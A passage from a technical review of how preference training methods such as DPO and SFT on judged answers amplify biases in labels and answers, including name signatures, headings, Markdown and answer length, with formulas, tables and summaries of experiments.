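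*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about typicality: even a perfect estimate of the reward behind the labels can preserve the bias, and more data doesn't remove it. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a model to pick up an irrelevant feature from preference pairs. The feature may predict the winner directly, as it does when the label source favours it. Or it may occur together with real quality. If thorough answers usually win and are usually long, for example, the model may learn to favour length even though no rater cares about it. Both depend on the distribution of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution fixes neither.

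### Shared bias and real quality look the same

If more votes don't remove the bias, one might still hope to detect it in them. Different raters have different biases, and a developer who knows who cast each vote could compare them. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, worked out how far such a comparison can go. In their model every rater $k$ has a personal bonus $\theta_k$ for the feature, and votes according to

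$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2) + \theta_k\,[f(y_1) - f(y_2)]\big)$$

They prove that the votes determine the differences between the raters' biases but do not constrain the average bias. For example, suppose three raters compare Markdown and plain versions of the same answers. The table gives three explanations of their votes.

| Rater | Picks Markdown | Bias if Markdown is worth 0 | Bias if it is worth 0.5 | Bias if it is worth 1 |
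|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 62% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 50% | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the first explanation, Markdown adds nothing to an answer's quality, and A and B are biased towards it. In the last, Markdown makes answers better, A judges it correctly, and B and C undervalue it. All three explanations predict the same votes, and in each, A's bias exceeds B's by 0.5 and B's exceeds C's by 0.5.

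If we add any number $c$ to the quality of every answer with the feature and subtract $c$ from every rater's bias, the two changes cancel in the formula above, so every vote stays equally likely. To show that the biases can't change in any other way without affecting the votes, we can start with two raters who judged the same pair, in which only one answer has the feature. Both respond to the same quality difference, so an alternative explanation that raises this difference by $c$ must lower both biases by $c$ to predict the same votes. The bias of a third rater who shares such a pair with either of them must shift by the same amount. The result therefore holds for the whole group as long as a chain of such shared pairs connects every rater to every other.

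The choice of explanation greatly affects the trained model. If Markdown is worth 0, 0.5 or 1, then with a beta of 0.1, an ideal model that starts out using Markdown 50% of the time would end up using it 50%, 99.3% or 99.995% of the time, respectively. The votes can't be used to choose between these models. Plain DPO has no term for the raters' biases, so it treats any preference they share as quality. The three raters above choose Markdown 62% of the time on average, but DPO's ideal model would use it 99% of the time.

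A rater's difference from the group average can't enter the model in the same way, because training doesn't use information about who gave each label. Opposite biases therefore partly cancel, but a bias that the raters share does not.

The theorem applies equally to AI judges, and it limits what an audit can show. Comparing a judge with human raters reveals only the difference between their biases. Even a test that varies one feature and keeps the content identical is limited, because someone has to decide that the feature adds no value. This is easy to decide for the name at the bottom of an answer, but harder for headings that make a long answer easier to read.

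### An experiment with signed answers

To test whether DPO absorbs a shared bias, Ferrara and colleagues needed a dataset in which they knew every rater's bias. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers with quality scores from GPT-4, and added signatures to most of them. The signatures drew on 89 first names from published lists, each suggesting both a gender (woman or man) and a race (black or white). Ferrara and colleagues call the names "gender-coded" and "race-coded" and stress that they are tracking a marker in the text, not measuring prejudice.

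The dataset has three kinds of pair:

- 2,887 pairs contain two different answers, either unsigned or signed with the same name, so only quality can affect the vote.
- 1,462 pairs contain one answer twice, under two names that differ only in the gender or only in the race they suggest.
- 2,828 pairs contain two different answers under names from different groups, so quality and bias can conflict.

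Sixty simulated raters then voted on the pairs, with four votes per pair. Each rater was a formula that used the model above to turn the rater's biases and the difference in GPT-4's scores into a probability. A bias of 1 counted as much as two points on GPT-4's ten-point scale.

The raters came in three classes of 20. All three classes favoured woman-coded names by similar amounts. One class strongly favoured black-coded names, another favoured them moderately, and the third slightly disfavoured them. The average bias was 1.00 towards woman-coded names and 1.13 towards black-coded names. When the same answer appeared under two names, the woman-coded name won 72% of the votes and the black-coded name won 67%. The black-coded name's share was lower despite the larger average bias because the third class voted against the other two.

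Ferrara and colleagues first trained a reference model by SFT on the answers that won most votes. They replaced the signatures in those answers with random names, because this step could otherwise have passed on some of the bias. They then ran DPO on 25,840 votes with a beta of 0.1, using three random seeds for each model. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 0.5B. For Llama 3.1 8B and, as a further check, Mistral 7B, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

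The test consisted of 300 new questions, each ending with a request to sign the answer with any name. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the 89 names and added these up by group.

| Model | Woman-coded, before DPO | Woman-coded, after DPO | Black-coded, before DPO | Black-coded, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 96.4% | 51.7% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 96.7% | 52.1% | 98.6% |
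| Mistral 7B | 46.6% | 98.8% | 50.3% | 99.5% |

When raters favoured a kind of name in roughly 70% of direct comparisons, the models trained on their labels favoured it more than 96% of the time. Results barely differed between seeds, with 95% intervals of at most 1.2 percentage points either way.

This happened while the models improved in other respects. A separate reward model, which scored the answers with the signatures removed, rated the DPO models' answers higher than the reference models'. The average change per token was also small, since a name takes up only a few tokens in an answer of about 200. A developer who checked only overall quality and overall distance from the reference model would have seen nothing wrong.

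Samples are a less reliable measure here than probabilities. The 0.5B reference model gave black-coded names a total probability of 52%, yet 79% of the signatures it produced were black-coded. Many of these names begin with the same few pieces, such as "La", and the sampling settings favoured those common beginnings over the many distinct white-coded names. After DPO, almost every signature was a black woman's name, and three names (Latisha, Latonya and Latoya) made up 87% of them.

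So the model may have learned to favour a few names rather than a whole group, and adding up probabilities can't rule that out. Another measurement suggests a more general preference. On held-out votes, the 0.5B model's implicit reward predicted the winner about 10 percentage points more often when the two names came from different groups than when they came from the same group.

### What the design proves

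The experiment shows that biased labels are enough to cause the shift. The reference models were close to balanced, and only the votes favoured one kind of name. Training on the same votes with the correction method proposed by Ferrara and colleagues kept the rates much closer to where they began, so DPO training itself is unlikely to be the cause.

It is less clear how strongly real labels affect real models. The simulated raters vote by the formula the theory assumes, whereas people and AI judges may weigh a feature differently from prompt to prompt. One pair in five contains the same text twice, which isolates the bias much better than ordinary preference data does. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

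A signature is also an unusually easy feature to learn, because the model can add one to any answer without making it worse. Lengthening an answer, by contrast, requires more content or padding, which affects its quality. The same paper's results with real raters, on length and formatting, are more mixed.

### Why training stops short of the ideal

The shift in signatures was large, but the formula predicts an even larger one. The table compares the observed and predicted shifts, using the votes on identical answers to set $\theta$ (0.95 for woman-coded names and 0.70 for black-coded names).

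| Odds multiplied by | Woman-coded | Black-coded |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal solution, beta 0.1 | 13,000 | 1,100 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 94 | 200 |

The 0.5B model still gave man-coded names a probability of 3.6%, hundreds of times what the ideal solution would have given them, although the gap between 96.4% and 99.99% looks small.

Part of the explanation is that training ended early. Suppose a share $p$ of votes favours the feature, and let $u$ be the difference in implicit reward between the two versions. Votes for the feature push $u$ up and votes against it push $u$ down. Averaging the two, the net push is proportional to

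$$p - \sigma(u)$$

The average DPO gradient reaches zero only when the model's predicted share of votes, $\sigma(u)$, equals the real share. At the start $u$ is zero, so the prediction is 50%. The real share for the woman-coded names was 72%. With beta at 0.1, multiplying the odds by 27 raises $u$ to only 0.33, a predicted share of 58%. Because beta was so small, the 0.5B model still had most of the way to go in fitting the votes when its signatures had already become 96% woman-coded.

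The DPO runs lasted 1,000 steps of 32 votes, little more than one pass through the data. When Ferrara and colleagues trained the 0.5B model with LoRA and then quadrupled the learning rate, the rates rose from 95.2% to 99.6% for woman-coded names and from 98.8% to 99.8% for black-coded ones. At the higher learning rate, training multiplied the odds by roughly 250 and 470, respectively. The second factor approaches the ideal 1,100. In another test, they built pairs meant to move the odds by a known amount, and 1,000 steps produced about two-thirds of the intended change on a logarithmic scale. They attribute the shortfall to the length of training.

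The ideal solution also assumes that the model can set the probability of every answer separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing one answer's probability changes many others. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also treats DPO as an ordinary prediction problem and focuses on how closely the model can match the true log-odds of the votes. Sharing parameters across answers can limit how much of a bias the model learns, or spread the bias to prompts and answers that the labels never covered.

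Shared beginnings among names may also affect which biases a model learns fastest. The formula predicts a larger shift for woman-coded names, because the votes favoured them more, but the black-coded names gained more in all three models. This could be because the black-coded names share beginnings, so raising the probability of one beginning makes several names more likely at once. Ferrara and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

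The experiment doesn't show how the shift depends on beta, because every run used a beta of 0.1 and training stopped early. The formula implies that raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the ideal multiplier for $\theta = 1$ from about 22,000 to about 7. In a short training run the difference could be much smaller.

The formula has no finite answer when a judge always chooses the version with the feature, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with Markdown on factual questions in Soumik's tests. In that case $p$ is 1 and the net push never reaches zero. Xia and colleagues warn that when preferences are nearly certain, DPO can overfit the labels, making the penalty for leaving the reference model ineffective. An AI judge that gives the same verdict every time can cause this even if its preference is slight, because a slight preference is enough to decide every tie. How far the model then moves depends mostly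 on how long the developer trains it.

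## Biases carried by the answers that are copied or compared

Ferrara and colleagues randomized the names in their SFT data because answers can be biased themselves. A model learns from the answers it copies or compares as well as from the preference labels, and the style of those answers depends on who wrote them.

### Selecting answers and copying them

In SFT on chosen answers, the judge selects answers and the model learns to copy them. Suppose half of all answers have headings, headings are unrelated to quality, and the judge favours them by 1.0 in log-odds. When only one of two equally good answers has headings, the judge picks the one with headings 73.1% of the time.

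If a share $p$ of all answers has headings, both answers in a pair have them with probability $p^2$, and the winner has them whatever the judge does. Exactly one answer has them with probability $2p(1-p)$. The share among the winners is therefore

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.731$$

If 50% of the sampled answers use headings, 62% of the winners will, and so will 62% of the answers from a model that copies the winners perfectly. If the developer samples new pairs from that model and repeats the procedure, the share rises to 72%, then to 82%, and passes 99% in the ninth round. Differences in quality between the answers would slow this down, because they would sometimes outweigh the headings.

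A single round of SFT on the winning answers has a limited effect, especially on a rare feature. If 1% of answers have headings, about 1.5% of the winners do, and SFT trains the model only toward that share. Even a judge that always prefers headings can't quite double the original 1%. DPO has no such limit. With the judge that produced the 1.5% figure and a beta of 0.1, the ideal DPO model goes from 1% to 99.6%.

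A model trained repeatedly on its own selected answers can end up the same as one trained with RLHF or DPO. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove that $t$ rounds give the same result as RLHF with a beta of $1/t$ if the selector chooses from a very large number of candidates each time. Ten such rounds would therefore produce the ideal DPO model for a beta of 0.1. With only two candidates per prompt, each round changes the model less, but the model still ends up producing only the answers that the selector's reward ranks highest.

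A feature can spread even if it is not part of the selection rule. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures that a classifier had labelled with high confidence, whatever the label was. The mix of subjects became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some subjects than others. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users whose tastes shift towards what the models show them. In this analysis, whichever output has an early advantage eventually dominates unless each round includes enough outside data.

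### Moving past the data

Whether DPO goes beyond its data has to be tested, since training usually stops well short of the ideal solution. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* using bold section headers, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headers per answer before training. They trained copies of the model on answers with fixed numbers of headers, then counted the headers in its answers to new prompts.

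| Method | Headers in the training answers | Headers per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 2 rejected | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 chosen, 3 rejected | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 6.1 |

A model trained with DPO to prefer answers with three headers over answers with two produced 81 headers and turned nearly every word into a header, although no answer in its training data had more than three. It had learned that more headers were better, and nothing in the data set an upper limit. Reversing the labels had the opposite effect, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headers changed almost nothing, so the difference within the pairs must be responsible.

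SFT on answers with two or three headers moved the model towards those numbers, which fits the copying account. But after SFT on answers with nine headers, the model overshot to an average of 24.6. A few runaway answers could raise the average that much, but the result still shows that SFT doesn't always reproduce the rate in its data.

### The writer's style and the judge's taste

The writer of the copied answers can affect a model's style more than the judge does. In the example above, one round with a biased judge raised the use of headings by 12 points, from 50% to 62%. Replacing a writer who uses headings in 30% of answers with one who uses them in 90% would raise the model's use of headings by 60 points, even without a judge.

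Experiments confirm that SFT passes on a writer's style in some detail. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell which model had written a text. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. When they instead fine-tuned two copies of the base model Qwen2.5 7B, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that student models also reproduce their teacher's characteristic sentence patterns, even after the formatting markers that come with the training data are removed.

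Early studies of AI feedback made it easy to credit the judge with improvements that came from the model that wrote the answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared using a strong model as a teacher, whose answers the student copies, with using it as a judge. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, whose answers come from GPT-3.5, and trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. To train with feedback, they first ran SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, they paired an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the student, asked GPT-4 or Claude to choose, and ran DPO with a beta of 0.05. The alternative was plain SFT on answers that GPT-4 or Claude had written to all the prompts.

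The model that had served as teacher or judge then compared each student's answers to 805 instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers. For most base models, the feedback recipe clearly beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on the strong model's answers matched or beat the feedback recipe for every base model. When the first stage of the feedback recipe also used the strong model's answers, the feedback added little or nothing, so much of its apparent benefit had come from making up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers.

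Sharma and colleagues explain this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's own answers improves the student, but the pairs contain too few good answers for it to catch up with the teacher, which it can do by copying the teacher's answers. This can't be the whole explanation for their main result, since half of the answers in their real pairs came from GPT-3.5. In another test, they swapped the pairs between two students, Mistral 7B and Llama 7B. Mistral won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% after training on pairs that included Llama's. Llama won 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. The swap made little difference given standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the success of feedback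 also depended on the model that received it.

The evaluation may have overrated copying, because GPT-4 and Claude were scoring imitations of their own answers. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending the result to human feedback, since people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one.

In later work, the claim that copying a strong model beats feedback has held only in some settings. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had already learned from answers by people and by GPT-4o, and DPO still raised its average benchmark score by about six points. A stronger teacher also isn't always better. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), some small students did worse with a 72-billion-parameter teacher than with a 3-billion-parameter one. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared several teachers on identical prompts,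 and the strongest, Kimi K3, produced the weakest student. The finding that students pick up their teachers' style has held up well. In the same 2026 study, the students' reasoning and answers were about as long as their teachers'.

### Labels from model size

If the source of the answers matters this much, a developer might drop the judge. A simple alternative is to have two models from the same family answer each prompt and always mark the larger model's answer as chosen. This rule does not itself favor length or headings, because it does not depend on what the answers contain.

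Geng and colleagues proposed this rule and explained it with their delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers, even if it could already write a better answer than either. In that case, SFT on the chosen answers would be useless or harmful, since the model would be copying answers worse than its own. In a first test, they kept only existing preference pairs whose answers came from models weaker than Llama 3. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

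Geng and colleagues then applied the rule at scale, using the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data but taking every chosen answer from Qwen2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen2.5 1.5B. Tülu 3's developers had used large models to write the original data and GPT-4o to judge it, and the judging alone cost about $10,000. DPO on the new pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs.

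Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Lee, Zhou and colleagues found that pairs from two weak reasoning models improved a stronger one about as much as pairs from DeepSeek-R1 with checked answers. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), however, pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered Qwen3 8B's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. On reasoning tasks in the same paper, the size rule agreed with known correct answers in about two-thirds of the pairs that could be checked, but fewer than a quarter of all pairs could be, mostly because both answers were usually wrong. Geng and colleagues found that preferring Qwen2.5 72B's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse, possibly because DPO pushed down rejected answers that were better than Tülu's own.

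Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. Let $w_c$ and $w_r$ be the parameters of the stronger and the weaker teacher, scaled to the same length. On average, training moves the student in the direction

$$w_c - w_r$$

Part of this direction points towards the truth, because the stronger teacher is closer to it. The rest comes from the other differences between the two teachers. With enough parameters, the teachers' random errors rarely line up with the student's own, so the useful part usually outweighs the rest. For example, with more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of pairs of teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate would improve a student that is 80% accurate, provided that training stops before it fits the teachers' errors.

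This proof is reassuring only if the differences between two language models resemble random errors. A difference in style, such as one model's habit of using headings, is not random because it recurs throughout the dataset.

### Guessing the label from one feature

Curci and colleagues built their reply on this point. They ask how well one could guess which answer was chosen by looking at a single surface feature. Suppose the larger model uses headings in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, with $p_c$ above $p_r$. The best strategy is to pick the answer with headings and toss a coin if both or neither has them. If the two models write independently, the accuracy is

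$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the larger model uses headings at a rate of 0.9 and the smaller at 0.3, independently of each other, only the larger model's answer has headings in 63% of pairs, and the guess is right. Only the smaller model's answer has them in 3%, and the guess is wrong. The remaining 34% are ties, where the coin flip is right half the time, so the total accuracy is 80%. The formula also holds without independence, because accuracy depends on the difference between how often only the larger model uses headings and how often only the smaller one does, which always equals the gap between their rates.

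DPO can't distinguish this from a strong label bias. When only one answer in a pair has headings, it is the chosen one 21 times out of 22. If nothing else in the text helped to predict the label, headings would earn a reward bonus of about 3, three times the bonus from the judge who picks the answer with headings 73% of the time. As with a judge's bias, more data doesn't help.

An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses headings more often in mathematics and less often in code, the gaps may cancel out, but a model trained on the data can still learn to prefer headings in mathematics and avoid them in code.

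Models of different sizes write answers that differ in ways a classifier can detect. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on answers from pairs of Qwen2.5 models, and these identified the writer correctly 63% to 86% of the time, depending on the pair. Some of that accuracy may reflect differences in quality rather than style. Curci and colleagues looked only at surface features. The larger model's answer was longer in about 82% of answer pairs from two Qwen3 models and in 87% from two Gemma 2 models. For two pairs of OLMo 2 models, length was almost no help in telling the answers apart. But a classifier given 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, could still distinguish them on grade-school mathematics problems. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation, it scored 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair.

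### One pair of models against many

To see whether this harms training, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B. In the original data, an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. The researchers replaced these answers with ones from a single pair of models, labelled by size, and did this for five different pairs. They then ran 1,000 steps of DPO with a version of the loss that divides by answer length.

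The original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT on four benchmarks by 4.80 percentage points. The five single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best of them raised it by only 0.67. Six other models also did better with the original data than with pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Training on the Qwen3 pairs left three of the six worse than before.

The original data had both more writers and a judge, so this comparison changes two things. The researchers therefore built another dataset with nine models as writers and no judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score, drew two models from different tiers for each prompt, and always labeled the answer from the higher tier as preferred. The table shows changes in the average score on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

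| Trained model | Many writers and a judge | One pair of writers (mean of five) | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

For the first three models, extra writers recovered between about a sixth and two-fifths of the loss. Mistral gained nothing, though it had little to recover. Most of the improvement was on an instruction-following benchmark, and Qwen1.5 4B got worse at mathematics and coding. Most of the nine writers were also not among the models in the single pairs, so the benefit may not come from diversity alone. A closer comparison pooled seven of the models from the single pairs and again used size to choose. With this pool, models gained at most 0.4 points over the single-pair average, and one lost slightly.

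The training records are consistent with the models having learned a shortcut. With single-pair data, the implicit reward ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one about 27 percentage points more often than with the original data, but the benchmark scores barely changed. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the labels could also have been easy to predict because the larger model's answers really were better in a consistent way. Removing the style differences and training again would have tested this directly, but they did not do so because the relevant features vary too much across such a mixed dataset.

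Their results also don't explain why the size rule worked so well for Geng and colleagues, who found that it did as well as judge-labelled data on two starting models, Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The later study's five pairs didn't include the Qwen2.5 pair that had done best in the earlier one, and most of the models it trained were smaller or had already been through full instruction training. Training on single-pair data was also sensitive to the learning rate, and higher rates sometimes left a model worse than before. The size rule seems to work in some setups but not others, and the style gap between the two writers is a plausible but unproven reason.

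### When the judge is fair and the pairs are not

Bringing back a judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem, even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose a judge compares answers from two writers and looks only at correctness. The stronger writer uses headings in 90% of answers and the other in 30%, and the judge prefers the stronger writer's answer 80% of the time. Headings then appear in 78% of the chosen answers (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 42% of the rejected ones. By the formula above, one could guess the label correctly 68% of the time from the headings alone, although the judge ignored them.

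Using many writers removes this association only if headings are unrelated to quality across the whole pool. If stronger models tend to use more headings or write longer answers, a fair judge will keep choosing those answers, and Curci and colleagues note that a larger pool doesn't obviously help. In the original OLMo 2 data, the chosen answer was the longer one in 55% of pairs. The judge may have favoured longer answers, or the better models may have written more, but DPO would train the model to prefer length in either case.

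## Longer and more formatted answers after training

The best-documented side effect of DPO is that answers get longer. Park and colleagues first showed this by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human labels from two datasets: the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and a set of Reddit post summaries. In both datasets, the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

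| Dataset | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 79.6 | 75.7 | 3.9 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 2.7 |

After training, the models' answers to new prompts were on average about twice as long as those in the training data, and their lengths fell well outside its typical range.

Newer datasets can have much wider length gaps between chosen and rejected answers. In the pairs that Curci and colleagues built from two Qwen3 models, the chosen answer was a median of 510 characters longer, compared with 64 in the original OLMo 2 data.

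### From a few tokens to twice the length

Park and colleagues trained models with betas of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the answers got longer as beta got smaller. The ideal solution to the DPO objective gives a rough estimate of how much longer they should get.

Suppose that each extra token adds a small amount $\lambda$ to an answer's reward, and that the lengths of the two answers in a pair vary independently with variance $s^2$. The label source then picks the longer answer slightly more often, and chosen answers are longer than rejected ones by about $g = \lambda s^2$ tokens on average. The ideal DPO model multiplies the probability of an answer with $\ell$ tokens by $e^{\lambda \ell/\beta}$. If the reference model's lengths follow a bell curve with the same variance, this raises the average length by $\lambda s^2/\beta$, so

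$$\text{added length} \approx \frac{g}{\beta}$$

For the dialogues, a difference of 3.9 tokens becomes 8 extra tokens at a beta of 0.5, 39 at 0.1 and 78 at 0.05, the last of which would double the average answer length. For the summaries, the increases are 5, 27 and 54 tokens, on top of an average of about 37. Roughly doubling the length is therefore optimal under the objective, even though the difference in the data looks negligible. This estimate is crude because real answer lengths have a long right tail, which makes the optimal shift larger, and training that stops early makes the actual shift smaller.

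Park and colleagues' results suggest that the extra length at a small beta is not a by-product of the model being freer to change in every respect. When they added a length penalty to the loss, models with a small beta moved further from the reference model than an ordinary DPO model with a beta of 0.5, yet their answers were about as short.

Answers also get longer early in training. In a run on the dialogues with a beta of 0.1, they had almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, was highest at that point. Over the rest of the two passes, the answers kept getting longer but the win rate did not improve. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO exploits length first and then fails to learn subtler features, and that GPT-4's bias toward long answers inflated the early win rate. A run with the length penalty improved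 steadily and ended with a higher win rate, which fits their explanation.

### Did the implicit reward extrapolate?

Park and colleagues attribute the longer answers to errors in the implicit reward on text unlike the training data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward on answers written by the trained model. They concluded that in DPO, as in RLHF, a reward that works well on the dataset becomes exploitable outside it.

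This evidence is weaker than it looks, because implicit reward partly correlates with length automatically when it is measured on the model's own answers. The implicit reward adds up how much more probable each token is under the trained model than under the reference model. In text that the trained model wrote, each token contributes a positive amount on average, because the model tends to produce tokens that training made more probable. Longer answers therefore get more implicit reward even if the model has no preference for length. The models trained with a length penalty also showed the correlation, although their answers were much closer in length to those of the reference model.

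A slight preference for length could also explain the missing correlation on the dataset. By the estimate above, an answer that is 74 tokens longer than average, one standard deviation in the dialogue data, would gain only about 0.05 in reward. That is too little to notice among the other influences on the implicit reward, but with a beta of 0.05 it multiplies the odds of the longer answer by almost 3. So the same preference, if it holds everywhere, could produce both the missing correlation and the long answers without any failure outside the data. The long answers are solid evidence that DPO amplifies length, but they don't establish the mechanism.

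### A bias in the loss

The other explanation blames the DPO loss rather than the labels. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the loss is itself sensitive to length. They start from the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and the rejected answer, $p_w$ and $p_l$, and compare how strongly the loss responds to each:

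$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_w}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_l}\right| = \frac{p_l}{p_w}$$

DPO's loss is more sensitive to the less probable of the two answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. If every token had a probability of 0.5, an answer of 20 tokens would have a probability of about one in a million, and one of 40 tokens about one in a trillion. Liu and colleagues reason that DPO therefore mainly raises the probability of the chosen answer when that is the longer one, and mainly lowers the probability of the rejected answer when that is longer. Lowering the probability of a long rejected answer doesn't necessarily make short answers more likely, so the two cases don't cancel, and the model drifts towards long answers.

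The formula is correct, but it doesn't describe what training does. Training changes the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly, and a change in the parameters that multiplies a tiny probability by 1.1 moves it only by a tiny amount. This exactly offsets the large response in the formula. In terms of the parameters, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

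where $u$ is the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected answer. Both log-probabilities carry the same weight, whatever the lengths. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, uses this form and concludes that the gradient encourages long answers if the chosen answers are systematically longer. That puts the cause back in the data.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that long answers have more influence on each update. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out that an answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 1 to the log-probability of a 100-token answer and 3 to that of a 300-token answer. But if long and short answers won equally often,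 the updates that raise and lower the probability of long answers would roughly cancel out. Balanced data would then produce longer answers only if Liu and colleagues' other claim is also true, that lowering the probability of one long answer mostly raises the probability of other long answers. That claim is plausible but needs to be tested.

Liu and colleagues tested a corrected loss that gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the end of the shorter one. Across versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, it made answers 10% to 40% shorter than plain DPO did. But they trained on UltraFeedback, where the chosen answers average 198 words and the rejected ones 175, according to *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). The corrected loss would shorten answers whether the labels or the DPO loss had made them longer, so the result doesn't show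 which was responsible.

### Telling the two explanations apart

To test whether the data or the loss makes answers longer, one could keep the loss and the answers fixed and change only the labels. If the longer answer won exactly half the time and was no better on average, length should stay the same if the data are the cause, but increase if the loss is. If the labels favoured short answers as strongly as they now favour long ones, answers should shrink about as readily as they now grow if the data are the cause, but shrink less if the loss is.

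Another test is to keep the labels and change the loss. If answers still grow when the loss averages over tokens instead of summing over them, the sum isn't necessary for the effect. Geng and colleagues divided by length in all their DPO runs, including the one in which a model learned to prefer three bold section headers over two and then wrote 81. The same model, Llama 3.2 3B, had written both answers in each pair, and every prompt asked for bold sections, so the model only had to learn that more of them were better. The researchers chose the training settings by results on a validation set, so 81 may be near the most the method produces. Still, the run shows that DPO can produce far more headers than its training examples contained, even without summing over tokens.

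The most direct comparison for length comes from Ferrara and colleagues, who trained the same models on the same human labels with several losses.

### Length and Markdown with real raters

Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset that records who gave each label. After removing ties, they had 30,847 judgments by 227 raters on 10,461 pairs of answers. They called an answer long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair, and formatted if it contained any Markdown.

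The raters favoured the two features almost equally. When only one answer was long, it won 73% of the votes, or 0.99 in log-odds. When only one answer contained Markdown, its advantage was 0.98 in log-odds. These numbers also reflect any real difference in quality, because the answers differed in content too.

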